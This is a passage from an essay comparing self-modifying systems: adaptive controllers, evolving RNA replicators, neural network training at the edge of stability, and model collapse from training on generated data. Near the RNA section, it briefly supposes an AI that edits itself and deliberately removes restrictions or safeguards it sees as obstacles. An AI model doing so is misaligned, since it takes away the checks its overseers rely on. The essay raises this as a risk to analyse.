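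Leakage makes the gain decay slowly, for instance by changing the rule to dk/dt = x² − 0.01k. With the same crosswind, the gain then settles at about 5.3. But the gain also decays in calm air. It falls until it is too low to hold the aircraft steady, and the error surges before the gain recovers. After a series of smaller surges, the error settles at 0.1, whereas the original rule would have brought it to zero.

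Projection puts a hard limit on the gain. A cap of 10 keeps the example safe if a = 1. But if damage raised a to 4, the stable range would shrink to between 4 and 7.2, and the cap would allow gains that crash the plane. So the engineer needs to know in advance which gains are safe, even though adaptive controllers are used because the aircraft may change. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear systems in which sensors can measure every internal variable. A related MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, notes that practically useful safety margins had remained an open problem since the early 1980s.

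Another approach, persistent excitation, supplies the information that Åström said was missing. The engineer keeps varying the command so that only the correct gains fit the data. This means shaking the aircraft on purpose, and harder when the disturbances are larger. The shaking must also be slow, because Rohrs and colleagues found that a fast oscillation destabilised their controller within seconds. They called the method part of a "delicate engineering tradeoff" rather than a cure. Åström suggested monitoring the data and switching the adaptation off when they contain too little information, on the principle "don't fit a model to bad data".

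Drifting gains sometimes recover without a crash. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe bursting, in which the gains drift until the output starts to swing. The swings provide enough information to bring the gains back, and the system runs quietly until the next burst. Bursting may be tolerable in a paper mill but is dangerous in an aircraft near the ground.

### Ashby's homeostat

In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that needed no model. His homeostat had four electrical units, each with a magnetic needle. The position of each needle controlled the current to all four units, so every needle affected the others. When a needle swung too far from the centre, a switch in its unit changed the wiring to another of 25 settings that Ashby had chosen at random. The switching went on until a wiring brought all the needles back to the centre. Nothing then triggered the switches,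 so the machine kept that wiring. If Ashby reversed a connection, the search began again.

The homeostat was not vulnerable to the kind of error that undermined the proofs, because it tested each wiring on the real machine. If a hidden lag had made a wiring unstable, the homeostat would have switched to another one.

But random search becomes impractical as systems grow. Suppose each part of a machine has an even chance of landing on a good setting in each attempt, and the search succeeds only when every part has one at the same time. Four parts need 16 attempts on average, 20 parts need about a million, and 100 parts need about 10^30. At a million attempts a second, the 100-part search would take millions of times the age of the universe. If the machine could test each part separately and keep the good settings, 100 parts would need only about 200 attempts. Ashby recognised this, and argued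 that large adaptive systems must consist of parts that can settle more or less independently.

The system must also survive its failed attempts. A bad wiring in the homeostat only pushed a needle too far, but an aircraft that tried out controller gains at random might crash on the first bad one.

### When a system outgrows its proof

In the crosswind example, the model left out the same lag throughout the flight, but the omission did no harm until the controller's own adjustments moved the gain to a level where the lag mattered. A stability proof covers a self-modifying system only while the proof's assumptions hold, and the system's modifications can turn a harmless simplification into a fatal one. Someone therefore has to check every version the system might become, not just the first, or restrict it to versions already checked, which is the aim of projection. The same difficulty arises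 in proofs about self-rewriting software.

Adaptive controllers modify themselves only modestly. They adjust a few numbers by a fixed rule, so a better gain doesn't make the outer loop better at finding gains. Their goals are also fixed, and the target of the controller of Rohrs and colleagues stayed the same even as the controller failed. A program that could rewrite its own adjustment rule or its target would have many more ways to leave the conditions that a proof covers, and capping one number wouldn't be enough to prevent that.

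## Self-copying RNA: when replication strips or builds genomes

Copying an RNA molecule, unlike retuning a controller, can change any part of it. RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases, whose order carries information, as in DNA. A copying error can swap, add or drop bases anywhere, and the altered copy then serves as the template for later copies. Biologists have repeated this process in test tubes for nearly sixty years. In some experiments the RNA lost most of its genome, while in others one molecule gave rise to a small ecosystem of interacting RNAs.

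### Spiegelman's experiment

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its genome is a single RNA molecule, with genes for its protein coat and for part of replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put this RNA in a tube with purified replicase and a supply of bases. They let the reaction run for 20 minutes, moved about a twelfth of the liquid to a fresh tube, and repeated this for 74 transfers. Any type of RNA that multiplied less than about twelvefold per tube would therefore dwindle. After the first 13 reactions, they cut the time in steps to 15, 10, 7 and finally 5 minutes, to keep favouring the molecules that were copied fastest.

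The RNA lost its ability to infect bacteria after the fourth transfer. By the 74th it had lost 83% of its length. The short version settled into steady copying after 1.5 minutes instead of 6, and then produced RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight. Since each molecule was only 17% as long, that comes to

2.6 / 0.17 ≈ 15

times as many new molecules per minute.

Losing the viral genes was an improvement by the only standard applied, which was how fast the RNA multiplied. In nature, the virus needs its coat to get from one bacterium to the next and its replicase gene to multiply once inside. In the tube there was nothing to infect, and the experimenters supplied the replicase, so the genes took time to copy and contributed nothing. Mills and colleagues had expected the RNA to shrink for this reason.

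The RNA kept what it needed to be copied in the tube, including the sequences that replicase recognises. Random fragments of the viral RNA can't complete a round of copying, however short they are. Repeated copying therefore preserved and even improved the RNA's ability to be copied, but destroyed its ability to infect bacteria, which the experiment didn't select for. The shrinking time limit doesn't explain this loss, because no full-length RNA was left by the ninth transfer, when each reaction still ran for the original 20 minutes.

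The loss was also irreversible in practice, because the RNA in the last tube had nothing from which to rebuild its missing genes. The researchers, however, could regrow any stage from samples they had frozen along the way.

### How long a genome can survive copying errors

Even when selection favours a sequence, copying errors can destroy it. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit, now called the error threshold, in 1971. Suppose the fittest sequence has L bases and the copying process gets each base wrong with probability u. The chance of a perfect copy is

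Q = (1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL).

Suppose also that the fittest sequence makes s copies in the time an average rival makes one. Only sQ of those copies are perfect. To hold its place in the population, the sequence needs sQ to be greater than one. Taking logarithms gives

L < ln(s)/u.

The quantity sQ is a loop gain. It is the number of perfect copies that each perfect copy produces, relative to the growth of everything else.

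With s = 10 and an error rate of 1%, ln(s) is about 2.3, so the maximum length is about 230 bases. At that length only one copy in ten is perfect, which cancels the tenfold advantage. The fittest sequence's share of the population shrinks well before this limit. It settles at (sQ − 1)/(s − 1), which is about 30% for a sequence of 100 bases and less than 4% for one of 200. Beyond 230 bases the sequence practically disappears, even though it still copies ten times faster than its rivals.

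Accuracy affects the limit much more than advantage does, because the limit grows only with the logarithm of the advantage. Raising s from 10 to 100 would extend the limit to 460 bases, while cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% would extend it to 2,300.

This creates a puzzle about the origin of life. Modern cells copy their genomes accurately because they have enzymes that correct errors, but the genes for those enzymes are longer than a genome could be without them. Early replicators apparently needed a long genome to copy accurately, but could not keep one until they did. This is a problem of recursive self-improvement in which the system has to pass a threshold before it can start improving.

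The derivation relies on strong assumptions. Under these assumptions, one sequence is best and all the others are equally inferior. Errors occur independently at each base, every error is harmful, and later errors never undo earlier ones. The population is so large that chance doesn't matter, and a molecule's copying rate doesn't depend on which other molecules are present.

The most important criticism is that many errors are harmless, because an RNA enzyme works by folding into a shape and many sequences fold into nearly the same shape. Ádám Kun, Mauro Santos and Eörs Szathmáry calculated in 2005, using data on two real RNA enzymes, that an error rate of 0.1% would allow genomes of more than 7,000 bases, about three times what the formula gives for s = 10. In that case, the enzyme's function survives in a changing population of related sequences.

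If copying errors are lethal, the mutants can't multiply and crowd out the original, so Eigen's error threshold doesn't apply. The population can still die out if each molecule leaves fewer than one working copy on average. At high error rates, a sequence that copies slowly but whose mutants mostly still work may also outcompete a faster one whose mutants mostly fail.

### Two copiers, one more accurate than the other

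Some RNA molecules can copy other RNA without any protein. In *RNA-catalyzed evolution of catalytic RNA*, Papastavrou, Horning and Joyce (2024) used two of these copiers to test how copying accuracy affects what survives. They had evolved the newer copier from the older one's population through 18 more rounds in the laboratory, in which copiers had to synthesise a complex RNA enzyme that worked.

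Both copiers then copied the hammerhead, a small RNA enzyme that cuts RNA. In each round, the copier made the hammerhead's complementary strand and used it as a template to make new hammerheads. The team attached the new molecules to magnetic beads by a piece of RNA that a working hammerhead could cut. Molecules that cut themselves loose went on to the next round.

Over the full cycle, the older copier got 81.4% of bases right and the newer one 89.1%. By round six with the older copier, most molecules had more than ten mutations in the 27 copied bases, and the sequences were close to random. After eight rounds, that population could barely cut anything. With the newer copier, the population averaged fewer than five mutations at the end and could still cut.

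Both populations had error rates above 1/27, or 3.7%, which should have ruined them under the crudest version of Eigen's rule. Papastavrou and colleagues attribute the survival of one to strong selection and to the hammerhead's tolerance of mutations, since only ten of its 27 bases allow no change. If errors fall evenly, the newer copier gets all ten right in about 32% of its copies and the older one in about 13%. This modest difference led to opposite outcomes because a threshold lay between the two rates.

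The experiment was limited to one run per copier. The older copier needed four times as much magnesium, which itself makes copying less accurate, so the result is more about accuracy than the copier's design. Some molecules that couldn't cut also got through selection, partly because the RNA link sometimes broke by itself, and this weakened the advantage of the working ones.

The successful population also changed in a way that resembles what happened in Spiegelman's tube. Its five most common new variants were three to eight times fitter overall than the original hammerhead, although all were worse at cutting, by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They were fitter because they were easier to copy, mostly through changes that loosened a tightly folded stem. Selection reduced cutting but did not eliminate it, because the test required some.

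Neither copier copied itself. The newer one is 182 bases long, and Papastavrou and colleagues estimate that it would need 97 to 98% accuracy to sustain its own evolution. Above that accuracy, the loop could become properly recursive, because a more accurate copier could maintain a longer sequence, which could in turn be a still more accurate copier.

One way around the problem is to make the copier smaller. Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, searched trillions of random sequences and found a copier that, once trimmed, has only 45 bases. It can make its complement with 94.1% accuracy and make itself from that complement, but only in separate reactions that each yield about 0.2% in 72 days. The second reaction also needs a ready-made six-base piece. At these yields, the loop's gain is far below one. Accuracy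 is also a problem. In the team's model, working copiers would make up less than 0.5% of a population at present error rates, and about 12% if accuracy rose to 97.4%, which another RNA copier has reached.

### Parasites and droplets

Spiegelman's RNA could lose its replicase gene and still be copied because the experimenters kept adding replicase. Norikazu Ichihashi's group, now at the University of Tokyo, built an RNA that has to supply its own replicase. It carries the gene for the main part of Qβ replicase, the enzyme Spiegelman used, and the experimenters add only the cell machinery that turns genes into proteins.

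If one of these molecules loses the gene, it becomes a parasite. It is shorter, so it is copied faster, and it uses replicase made by the intact molecules, the hosts. *Survive and evolve, dynamics of cooperative RNA replicators in a compartment*, a post by members of the group, notes that the biologist John Maynard Smith raised this problem for cooperating replicators in general. In a well-mixed tube, parasites can take over the replicase until too few hosts remain to make more, and replication stops. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) write in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* that parasites arise readily in both models and experiments, and would cause extinction if nothing held them back.

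Ichihashi's group held parasites back with tiny droplets of water in oil. A parasite can use only the replicase in its own droplet. If molecules scatter at random with an average of one parasite per droplet, about 37% of droplets have none, and hosts multiply freely in those. Droplets full of parasites soon produce little RNA of any kind. Selection therefore acts on groups of molecules as well as on single molecules. *Multilevel Selection in Models of Prebiotic Evolution II* reports that models of interacting RNA replicators need some arrangement of this kind to maintain complexity.

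In *Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system*, Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues (2016) found that host and parasite RNA populations rose and fell in regular cycles only in droplets. The cycle is delayed negative feedback. Plentiful hosts let parasites spread, and the parasites reduce the number of hosts. The parasites then run short of replicase, so the hosts can recover.

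### From one replicator to five

*Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi, 2022) describes a longer run by the group with a more elaborate outcome. The run began with a single type of host RNA about 2,000 bases long and continued for 240 rounds of replication. After each five-hour round, the team mixed one part of the old droplets with four parts of fresh ones and stirred hard, so that droplets fused, split and exchanged their contents.

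After 43 rounds, the population contained a host lineage and a parasite lineage (Quanta Magazine, 2022). More lineages followed, and for a long time their shares of the population fluctuated wildly, with a host lineage sometimes making up nearly the whole population and sometimes becoming undetectable. The shares steadied after about round 190, and three host lineages and two parasite lineages persisted together for roughly the last 50 rounds.

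By then the hosts differed in how they multiplied. The team let each host make its replicase, stopped further production, and measured which RNAs that replicase could copy. At the start, a single RNA copied itself. At round 120, there were two hosts, each dependent on its own replicase. Near the end, there were three hosts and two parasites, and the replicase of one host, HL2, copied all five. HL1 could use its own replicase or HL2's, while HL3 relied largely on HL2's. One parasite multiplied only with HL2's replicase, and the other could use any of the three.

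The best host didn't win, according to the team, because each parasite held back a different host. HL2 was a little faster than HL1 and better at resisting the general parasite, so it would have driven HL1 out if it hadn't had a specialist parasite of its own. When the team removed the specialist from a computer simulation, HL2 eliminated HL1. When they removed the general parasite instead, HL1 eliminated HL2, and the specialist died with its host. So the parasites, which had lost most of their genome, preserved variety among the hosts, which had not.

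The laboratory evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence from the simulation. Removing HL2 made its specialist parasite die out, as predicted, but the other removals failed because the missing RNA soon came back through contamination or new mutations. When the team restarted the experiment with one purified RNA from each lineage, four lasted at least 22 rounds but HL3 quickly vanished, so it may have depended on an RNA that nobody had isolated. Two repeat experiments also ended with several coexisting lineages, but both began with droplets from round 76 of the main run rather than from scratch.

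A companion study, *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity*, simulated networks with many combinations of copying rates. Networks of two or three members could persist under a wider range of rates if one member was a parasite than if all were hosts. This fits the idea that parasites helped build the network.

The process produced variety and a division of roles across the population, but no single molecule became more complex, and each host still encoded only the replicase. Random mutations also did steady damage. In an earlier experiment, the group found that about 60% of a host population made no working replicase.

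### The same system, driven to extinction

The group later put RNA from the diversified population into an automated reactor, which stirred the droplets and replaced some of them more often. *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system* reports that the population lost much of its diversity and then repeatedly died out over 5,000 hours, about four times as long as the original run.

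Tests on individual RNAs suggested that diversity was lost mainly because the time between dilutions was shorter. A lineage that copies well but slowly gets washed out before it catches up. The extinctions came later, after highly competitive parasites appeared and hosts that replicated poorly became dominant.

AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) gives a possible explanation for why selection would let poor replicators take over. Frequent mixing spread the parasites and lowered the number of hosts. In a small population, chance can outweigh selection, so harmful mutations build up. Those mutations slow replication and shrink the population further, which gives chance even more influence. This positive feedback can end in extinction. The researchers say only that this may have happened. The reactor changed both the mixing and the time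 between dilutions, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Either way, the starting population already had the variety and interdependence that had kept it stable for 50 rounds, but these didn't protect it once the timing changed. The network had evolved under a fivefold dilution every five hours, and its stability depended on that schedule, much as a self-tuning controller's proof depends on the lags its designer assumed.

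### Selection without foresight

In these experiments, structure lasted when molecules that lost it were soon copied less. The hammerhead had to cut to reach the next round, so a sufficiently accurate copier could preserve that ability. Droplets made a host's success depend partly on the replicase in its own droplet. In Spiegelman's tube, losing a gene carried no penalty, and frequent mixing in the reactor protected parasites from the effects of harming nearby hosts. Copying also had to be accurate enough, because a penalty for losing a function doesn't help if hardly any copies still have it.

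The error threshold applies poorly to software. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so an AI system wouldn't decay just from being copied many times. Rewriting is riskier than copying. If an AI rewrote 100 parts of itself with a 1% chance of breaking each, only about 37% of the new versions would be fully intact. But it could test the new version before using it and keep the old one in case the test failed.

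RNA also has no foresight. A molecule that loses its replicase gene multiplies faster now, even if this will eventually leave every molecule in the droplet without the replicase it needs to be copied. An AI editing itself might predict that removing a slow check would cause trouble later, and leave the check in place. This advantage depends on the AI's goals. An AI that regarded a restriction as an obstacle could use the same foresight to remove it deliberately, in one edit. And if its developers selected versions by speed alone, as Spiegelman's transfers selected RNA, a version that kept its slow safeguards could still lose to one that had dropped them.

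## Neural network training at the limit of stability

Unlike RNA, which changes through random copying errors, a neural network in training changes through calculation. The network is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its loss measures how wrong its outputs are. In gradient descent, the basic method of training, a computer calculates the direction in which the loss falls fastest, moves all the parameters a little that way, and repeats the process from the new position. These steps also carry the network into regions where the loss curves more steeply, and a step of the same size can then increase the loss.

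### When a step is too long

Think of the loss as the height of a valley floor and walls, and let x be the distance from the lowest point. If the valley has a constant curvature s, the loss is ½sx² and its slope is sx. With a step size h, one step of gradient descent changes x to

x − hsx = (1 − hs)x.

If h = 0.1 and s = 19, the factor is −0.9. Each step overshoots the bottom and lands on the opposite wall, slightly closer to the bottom than before, and after 50 steps only about 0.5% of the original distance remains. If s = 21, the factor is −1.1 and each step lands further out than the last, as in any loop whose negative feedback is too strong. The boundary is a factor of −1, which occurs at s = 2/h, or 20 here.

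The curvature of a real network's loss varies by direction, and its largest value is called the sharpness. If the curvature in even one direction exceeds 2/h, where h is the step size, the parameters leave the valley. Textbooks therefore advised a step size small enough to keep the sharpness below 2/h.

### The edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained eleven small networks on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and calculated every step from the whole training set. They also trained three standard image networks on all of CIFAR-10, and a transformer, the design behind today's language models, on text.

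Sharpness tended to rise as the networks learned. In one network with a step size of 0.01, it climbed to the limit of 200, and the parameters began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction. The swings grew, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. The sharpness then stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of training, while the loss kept falling unevenly. In a valley of constant curvature, the parameters would have diverged. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability and found it in all these kinds of network.

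Training can stay below the limit of stability, but it is very slow. Training one standard image network with almost infinitely small steps raised its sharpness from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A step size small enough to remain stable throughout would have needed at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, which is stable only up to a sharpness of 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps.

Another experiment showed that the step size held the sharpness down. The team let a network's sharpness settle at a limit of 200, then cut the step size to raise the limit to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit. Researchers have not explained why it rises.

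### How the swings correct themselves

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why the swings don't grow forever. Real valleys widen and narrow along their length. A network on the wall, at distance x from the floor, has an extra loss of ½sx², where s is the curvature across the valley. Moving along the valley to where s is smaller reduces this loss, so gradient descent pushes the network that way. The push is proportional to x², so swings to the left and to the right both push towards flatter ground, and their effects add up.

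Squared oscillations also caused the drift in the self-tuning controllers that Rohrs and colleagues simulated, but there they pushed a gain towards instability, whereas in neural network training they push the sharpness away from it.

A small example shows the whole cycle. With a step size of 0.1, let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds its limit of 20, and suppose that each step changes x and y as follows:

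x → −(1 + 0.1y)x

y → y + 0.001(1 − x²).

The first line is the earlier formula with a sharpness of 20 + y. In the second line, the 1 represents the steady sharpening that comes with learning, and −x² represents the push towards lower sharpness.

If training starts at the limit with a swing of 0.01, the swing is too small to affect the sharpness for about 300 steps, and the sharpness creeps up to about 20.3. Meanwhile the swing grows, imperceptibly at first and then by nearly 3% a step. Once the swing passes 1, the sharpness starts to fall, but the swing keeps growing until the sharpness is back at 20. By then the swing is about 3.5. It then starts to shrink, but stays large enough for a while to drive the sharpness down to about 19.7. When the swing drops below 1, the sharpness starts rising and the cycle begins again.

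Above the limit, the swing grows by positive feedback, because a larger swing leads to a still larger one. But a larger swing also lowers the sharpness that makes it grow, which is negative feedback. Similarly, a TRIGA reactor survives its pulses because the surge itself brings the gain back down. Damian and colleagues show that a change of variables turns their equations into the classic predator-prey model, which produces cycles like those of the hosts and parasites in Ichihashi's droplets.

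The network keeps learning throughout, in every direction that doesn't raise the sharpness. In effect, gradient descent minimises the loss under an implicit limit that keeps the sharpness from exceeding 2/h. This limit can affect what the network learns as well as how fast. According to *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026), the effect on any group of training examples depends on how the direction that improves performance on them lines up with the direction that changes the sharpness. Reducing the sharpness can therefore improve performance on some examples and worsen it on others, and the average loss wouldn't show this.

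The proof by Damian and colleagues covers only one unstable direction at a time, and it assumes the steady sharpening rather than explaining it. The return to stability also depends on the shape of the loss, because in a valley that never widens, the swings could not push the weights towards a flatter region.

### Central flows and adaptive steps

Networks often swing in several unstable directions at once. These swings interact, often chaotically, and their exact course is very hard to analyse. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) found that they could predict training without working out that course. Swings to the left and right average to zero over time, but x² has a positive average, which must be just large enough to offset the steady sharpening. Otherwise, the sharpness would keep rising or falling. In the example above,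 x² must average 1.

This condition determines a smooth path, the central flow, which stayed close to the actual training path in a range of image and sequence networks. The loss along the central flow never rises. The measured loss is higher and more erratic because the real network bounces between the valley walls above this path. The central flow predicts the training path less accurately when step sizes are very large and after large spikes in the loss.

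The same analysis covers adaptive optimisers, which adjust their own step sizes. RMSProp, a close relative of the Adam method that most developers use for language models, takes shorter steps when recent gradients have been large. Swings still push the sharpness down, but they also enlarge the gradients, which shortens the steps and raises the sharpness limit. This adds a second negative feedback to the first. In a simplified version with one step size for the whole network, the steps settle on average at the largest stable size, although the program never measures the curvature.

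Flatter regions of the loss also allow longer steps, so the push towards them slows learning at first but speeds it up later. When the team removed this push from their equations but kept the step-size adjustment, the loss fell more slowly in the long run. Ordinary training comes closest to recursive self-improvement here, because earlier progress improves the conditions for later progress.

The theory is still incomplete. *The Road Taken* (2026) finds that several families of optimiser sometimes settle away from the predicted limit, by amounts that depend on the optimiser. *Edge Flow* (2026) offers another smooth model of gradient descent at the limit of stability, but notes that the overall dynamics are hard to analyse even for simple bowl-shaped losses.

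### Training on random batches

Most of this work calculates each step from all the training data, which takes too much computation for large networks. Engineers instead use a small random batch for each step. The sharpness of the full loss then stays below 2/h, and the smaller the batch, the lower it stays.

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity, batch sharpness, reaches the limit. Batch sharpness is the average curvature of each batch's own loss along the step that batch produces. They checked this by suddenly raising the step size h or shrinking the batch. Before batch sharpness had reached 2/h, the change only made the network wobble more. Afterwards, the same change made the network leave its valley, although it later settled again.

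*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) extended the self-stabilisation account to explain the gap. Random batches keep jolting the network up the valley walls, so the swings persist below the limit and continue to push the sharpness down. The gap is proportional to the variance of the jolts, so cutting the batch size to a quarter, which makes the variance about four times as large, should make the gap about four times as wide. The predictions matched measurements on small image networks.

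Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for language models in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* They examined over 3,000 saved states from more than 100 training runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each state, they held the curvature fixed, corrected for directions in which the loss curves downwards, and simulated further training with various step sizes. A run was at the edge of stability if the simulation diverged at a step size close to the one used in training.

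Many runs trained at the limit of stability, but not when batches were small or the step size had fallen far enough. Some runs went well past the limit. With a peak step size of 0.04, the largest stable step was on average a tenth of the one in use. Those runs didn't diverge, but they finished with a higher loss. Self-stabilisation can therefore keep training going at a step size too large to train well.

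### Loss spikes in large runs

Large training runs sometimes become unstable. *COPUS* (2026) reports that the loss spiked on about 20 occasions while Google's team was training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. Each time, the team went back about 100 steps to a saved copy and skipped the batch that had set off the spike. The developers of OPT, another large model, lowered the step size before restarting.

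*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes such repairs in unusual detail. During training of the largest model, with 375 billion parameters, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The developers resumed from a copy saved shortly before. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked within a few steps of it. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared later. An automatic monitor then restarted the run more than forty times from one saved copy, until going back to an earlier copy got the run past the spikes.

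The developers saved a copy of the model about every 250 steps, and 40 times they went back to a copy older than the latest one. About 59% of the spikes they counted occurred in stretches of training they later threw away, some of which they had replayed several times. The finished model's training history therefore looks much calmer than the full training process. They also capped the size of the gradient, which helps limit the damage from a single bad step. The gradient's size was of little use for predicting spikes, because it was informative only in the last ten steps before one.

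Some spikes are clearly linked to the stability limit. COPUS, a system that changes the batch size during training, raises the step size when it enlarges the batch. Adam's record of recent gradients takes a few steps to adjust, and until it does, Adam's steps exceed the limit. The link is less certain for spikes in general. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, compares a spike to a ball thrown out of a stiff valley, but treats this as an analogy unless someone shows that the run crossed a stability threshold.

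Other failures come from rounding. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) examines "time-bomb spikes", in which a run looks healthy for most of its length and then deteriorates irreversibly. A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 1,000 to all of them does not change the probabilities. AdamW, the common variant of Adam, makes the average score drift, which would be harmless with exact arithmetic. But developers often use a 16-bit number format that stores numbers near 1,000 only in steps of 4. Scores of 1,000 and 1,001 become identical, so the model gives the two words the same probability.

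In their experiments, rounding errors grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. When the team calculated the final layer more precisely, the scores still grew, but training stayed stable for as long as they ran it. Replacing AdamW with a simpler optimiser in that layer stopped nearly all the growth. The team also studied a faster kind of spike, which skipping troublesome batches only postponed.

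Self-stabilisation can't stop the drift, because it works through the loss, which the drift doesn't affect until the rounding errors become serious. The self-tuning controller in a steady crosswind failed in much the same way. A common remedy, z-loss, supplies the missing negative feedback by adding a penalty for large scores to the loss.

### A learner that can't change how it learns

Like a self-tuning controller, a network in training changes its parameters but not the way it learns. Its developers choose the loss and the update rule, and they decide when to go back to a saved copy. The edge of stability therefore shows only that a process with a fixed rule and a fixed target can keep working while it repeatedly crosses a threshold.

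The time bombs suggest what could go wrong if a system chose its own update rule. Changing the optimiser in a single layer determined whether some runs survived, yet there was little sign of trouble in the loss until late in training. A system that compared rules by their early results could easily pick one that later made its training fail. The training data in these experiments also came from outside the system, unlike when developers train a model on its own output.

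## AI models trained on their own output

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, and earlier models wrote a growing share of that text. Developers also use models to generate training data deliberately. When each generation of models trains on the output of earlier ones, losses of variety and accuracy can build up, which is called model collapse.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

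The simplest example is a bell curve, or Gaussian. It has only two parameters, the mean and the variance, which measures its width. We draw 100 numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1, fit a new curve to them, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeat.

The standard fit, maximum likelihood, sets the variance to the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n for n numbers. After 100 generations, the expected variance is

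(1 − 1/100)^100 ≈ 0.37.

That figure is an average, and a few runs with unusually high variance pull it up. A typical run keeps only about 13% of its starting variance. Larger samples delay the loss but don't prevent it. With 1,000 numbers per generation, the expected variance takes 1,000 generations to fall to 37% of its starting value.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at 1, but the curve still collapses. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel out. For example, a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original variance. With 100 numbers per generation, the factor usually differs from 1 by only about 14%, yet the typical variance drops to 36% of its starting value after 100 generations and to 0.004% after 1,000. The average stays at 1 only because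 a tiny share of runs have enormous variances.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that with unbiased estimates and any fixed sample size, the variance goes to zero with probability 1. The mean also drifts. In the example, each fit moves it by about a tenth of the curve's current width, so the moves shrink as the curve narrows, and the curve usually ends as a spike away from the original mean.

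Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), shows that a model trained repeatedly on its own output collapses unless the data grow quickly enough or the modeller keeps the old data. For instance, if the sample size starts at 100 and doubles every generation, the maximum-likelihood fit loses only about 2% of its expected variance in total.

A word that makes up 1% of a text has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100 words. If it doesn't appear, a model trained on that sample gives it a probability of zero, and the word can never come back. The loss is as permanent as the loss of a gene in Spiegelman's tube, but it happens by chance, without selection against the word.

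### Collapse in a language model

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters. They trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on similar text from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Then they gave the model each block of 64 tokens, or word pieces, from the articles and had it write the next 64. They trained the next generation on this output, which was as large as the original dataset.

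Perplexity got worse by 20 to 28 points over the generations when later models trained on none of the original data, but the damage was minor when their training data included a random 10% of it each time. Later models wrote more of the text that the first model would have considered very likely, but also more that it would almost never have produced, so they were losing variety and picking up errors at the same time. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model continued with text about something that "had been translated into more than 100" languages.

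The paper separates early collapse, in which a model loses rare events, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. The experiment mostly shows early collapse. Its setup also favoured collapse, because the team discarded all the original data, which few developers would do. They also generated text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations and so narrows the output even without retraining.

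### Keeping the old data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected to the first of these choices because new training data usually join the old data instead of replacing them. They trained small language models, of 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories and had each generation write a new set of stories as large as the original. The error on unseen stories rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old.

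The larger amount of data explained only part of the difference. When the team replaced the old stories with a purely synthetic set as large as the accumulated one, the models still got worse, but more slowly.

The arithmetic is simple if the model only has to estimate an average. Count the squared error from the first real sample as 1, and suppose each round adds a batch of the same size, drawn from the latest estimate. If new batches replace old ones, each round adds its full sampling error, and the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit. If batches accumulate, the batch in round k makes up only 1/k of the pool and adds 1/k² to the squared error. The total is

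1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64,

however long the process runs.

Accumulating data keeps the error bounded, but it doesn't improve the estimate. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, point out that a learner who used only the first real sample would have an error of 1. Adding all the synthetic data makes the estimate 64% worse than that.

Accumulating data doesn't preserve everything. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a similar test with an image model trained on 200,000 photographs of faces. The error still rose slowly when data accumulated. The model kept major differences between faces, such as gender, but seemed to stop generating details such as glasses.

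### How much real data is enough

On the actual web, people keep adding new writing to the pool, and nobody can reliably tell it from the models' writing. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out exactly when a Gaussian fit survives this. In each round a new batch joins the pool, part of it real and part of it from the latest fit, and the next fit treats all the data alike. Let r be the real fraction of the batch and w the batch's share of the enlarged pool. The fit converges to the true distribution if and only if

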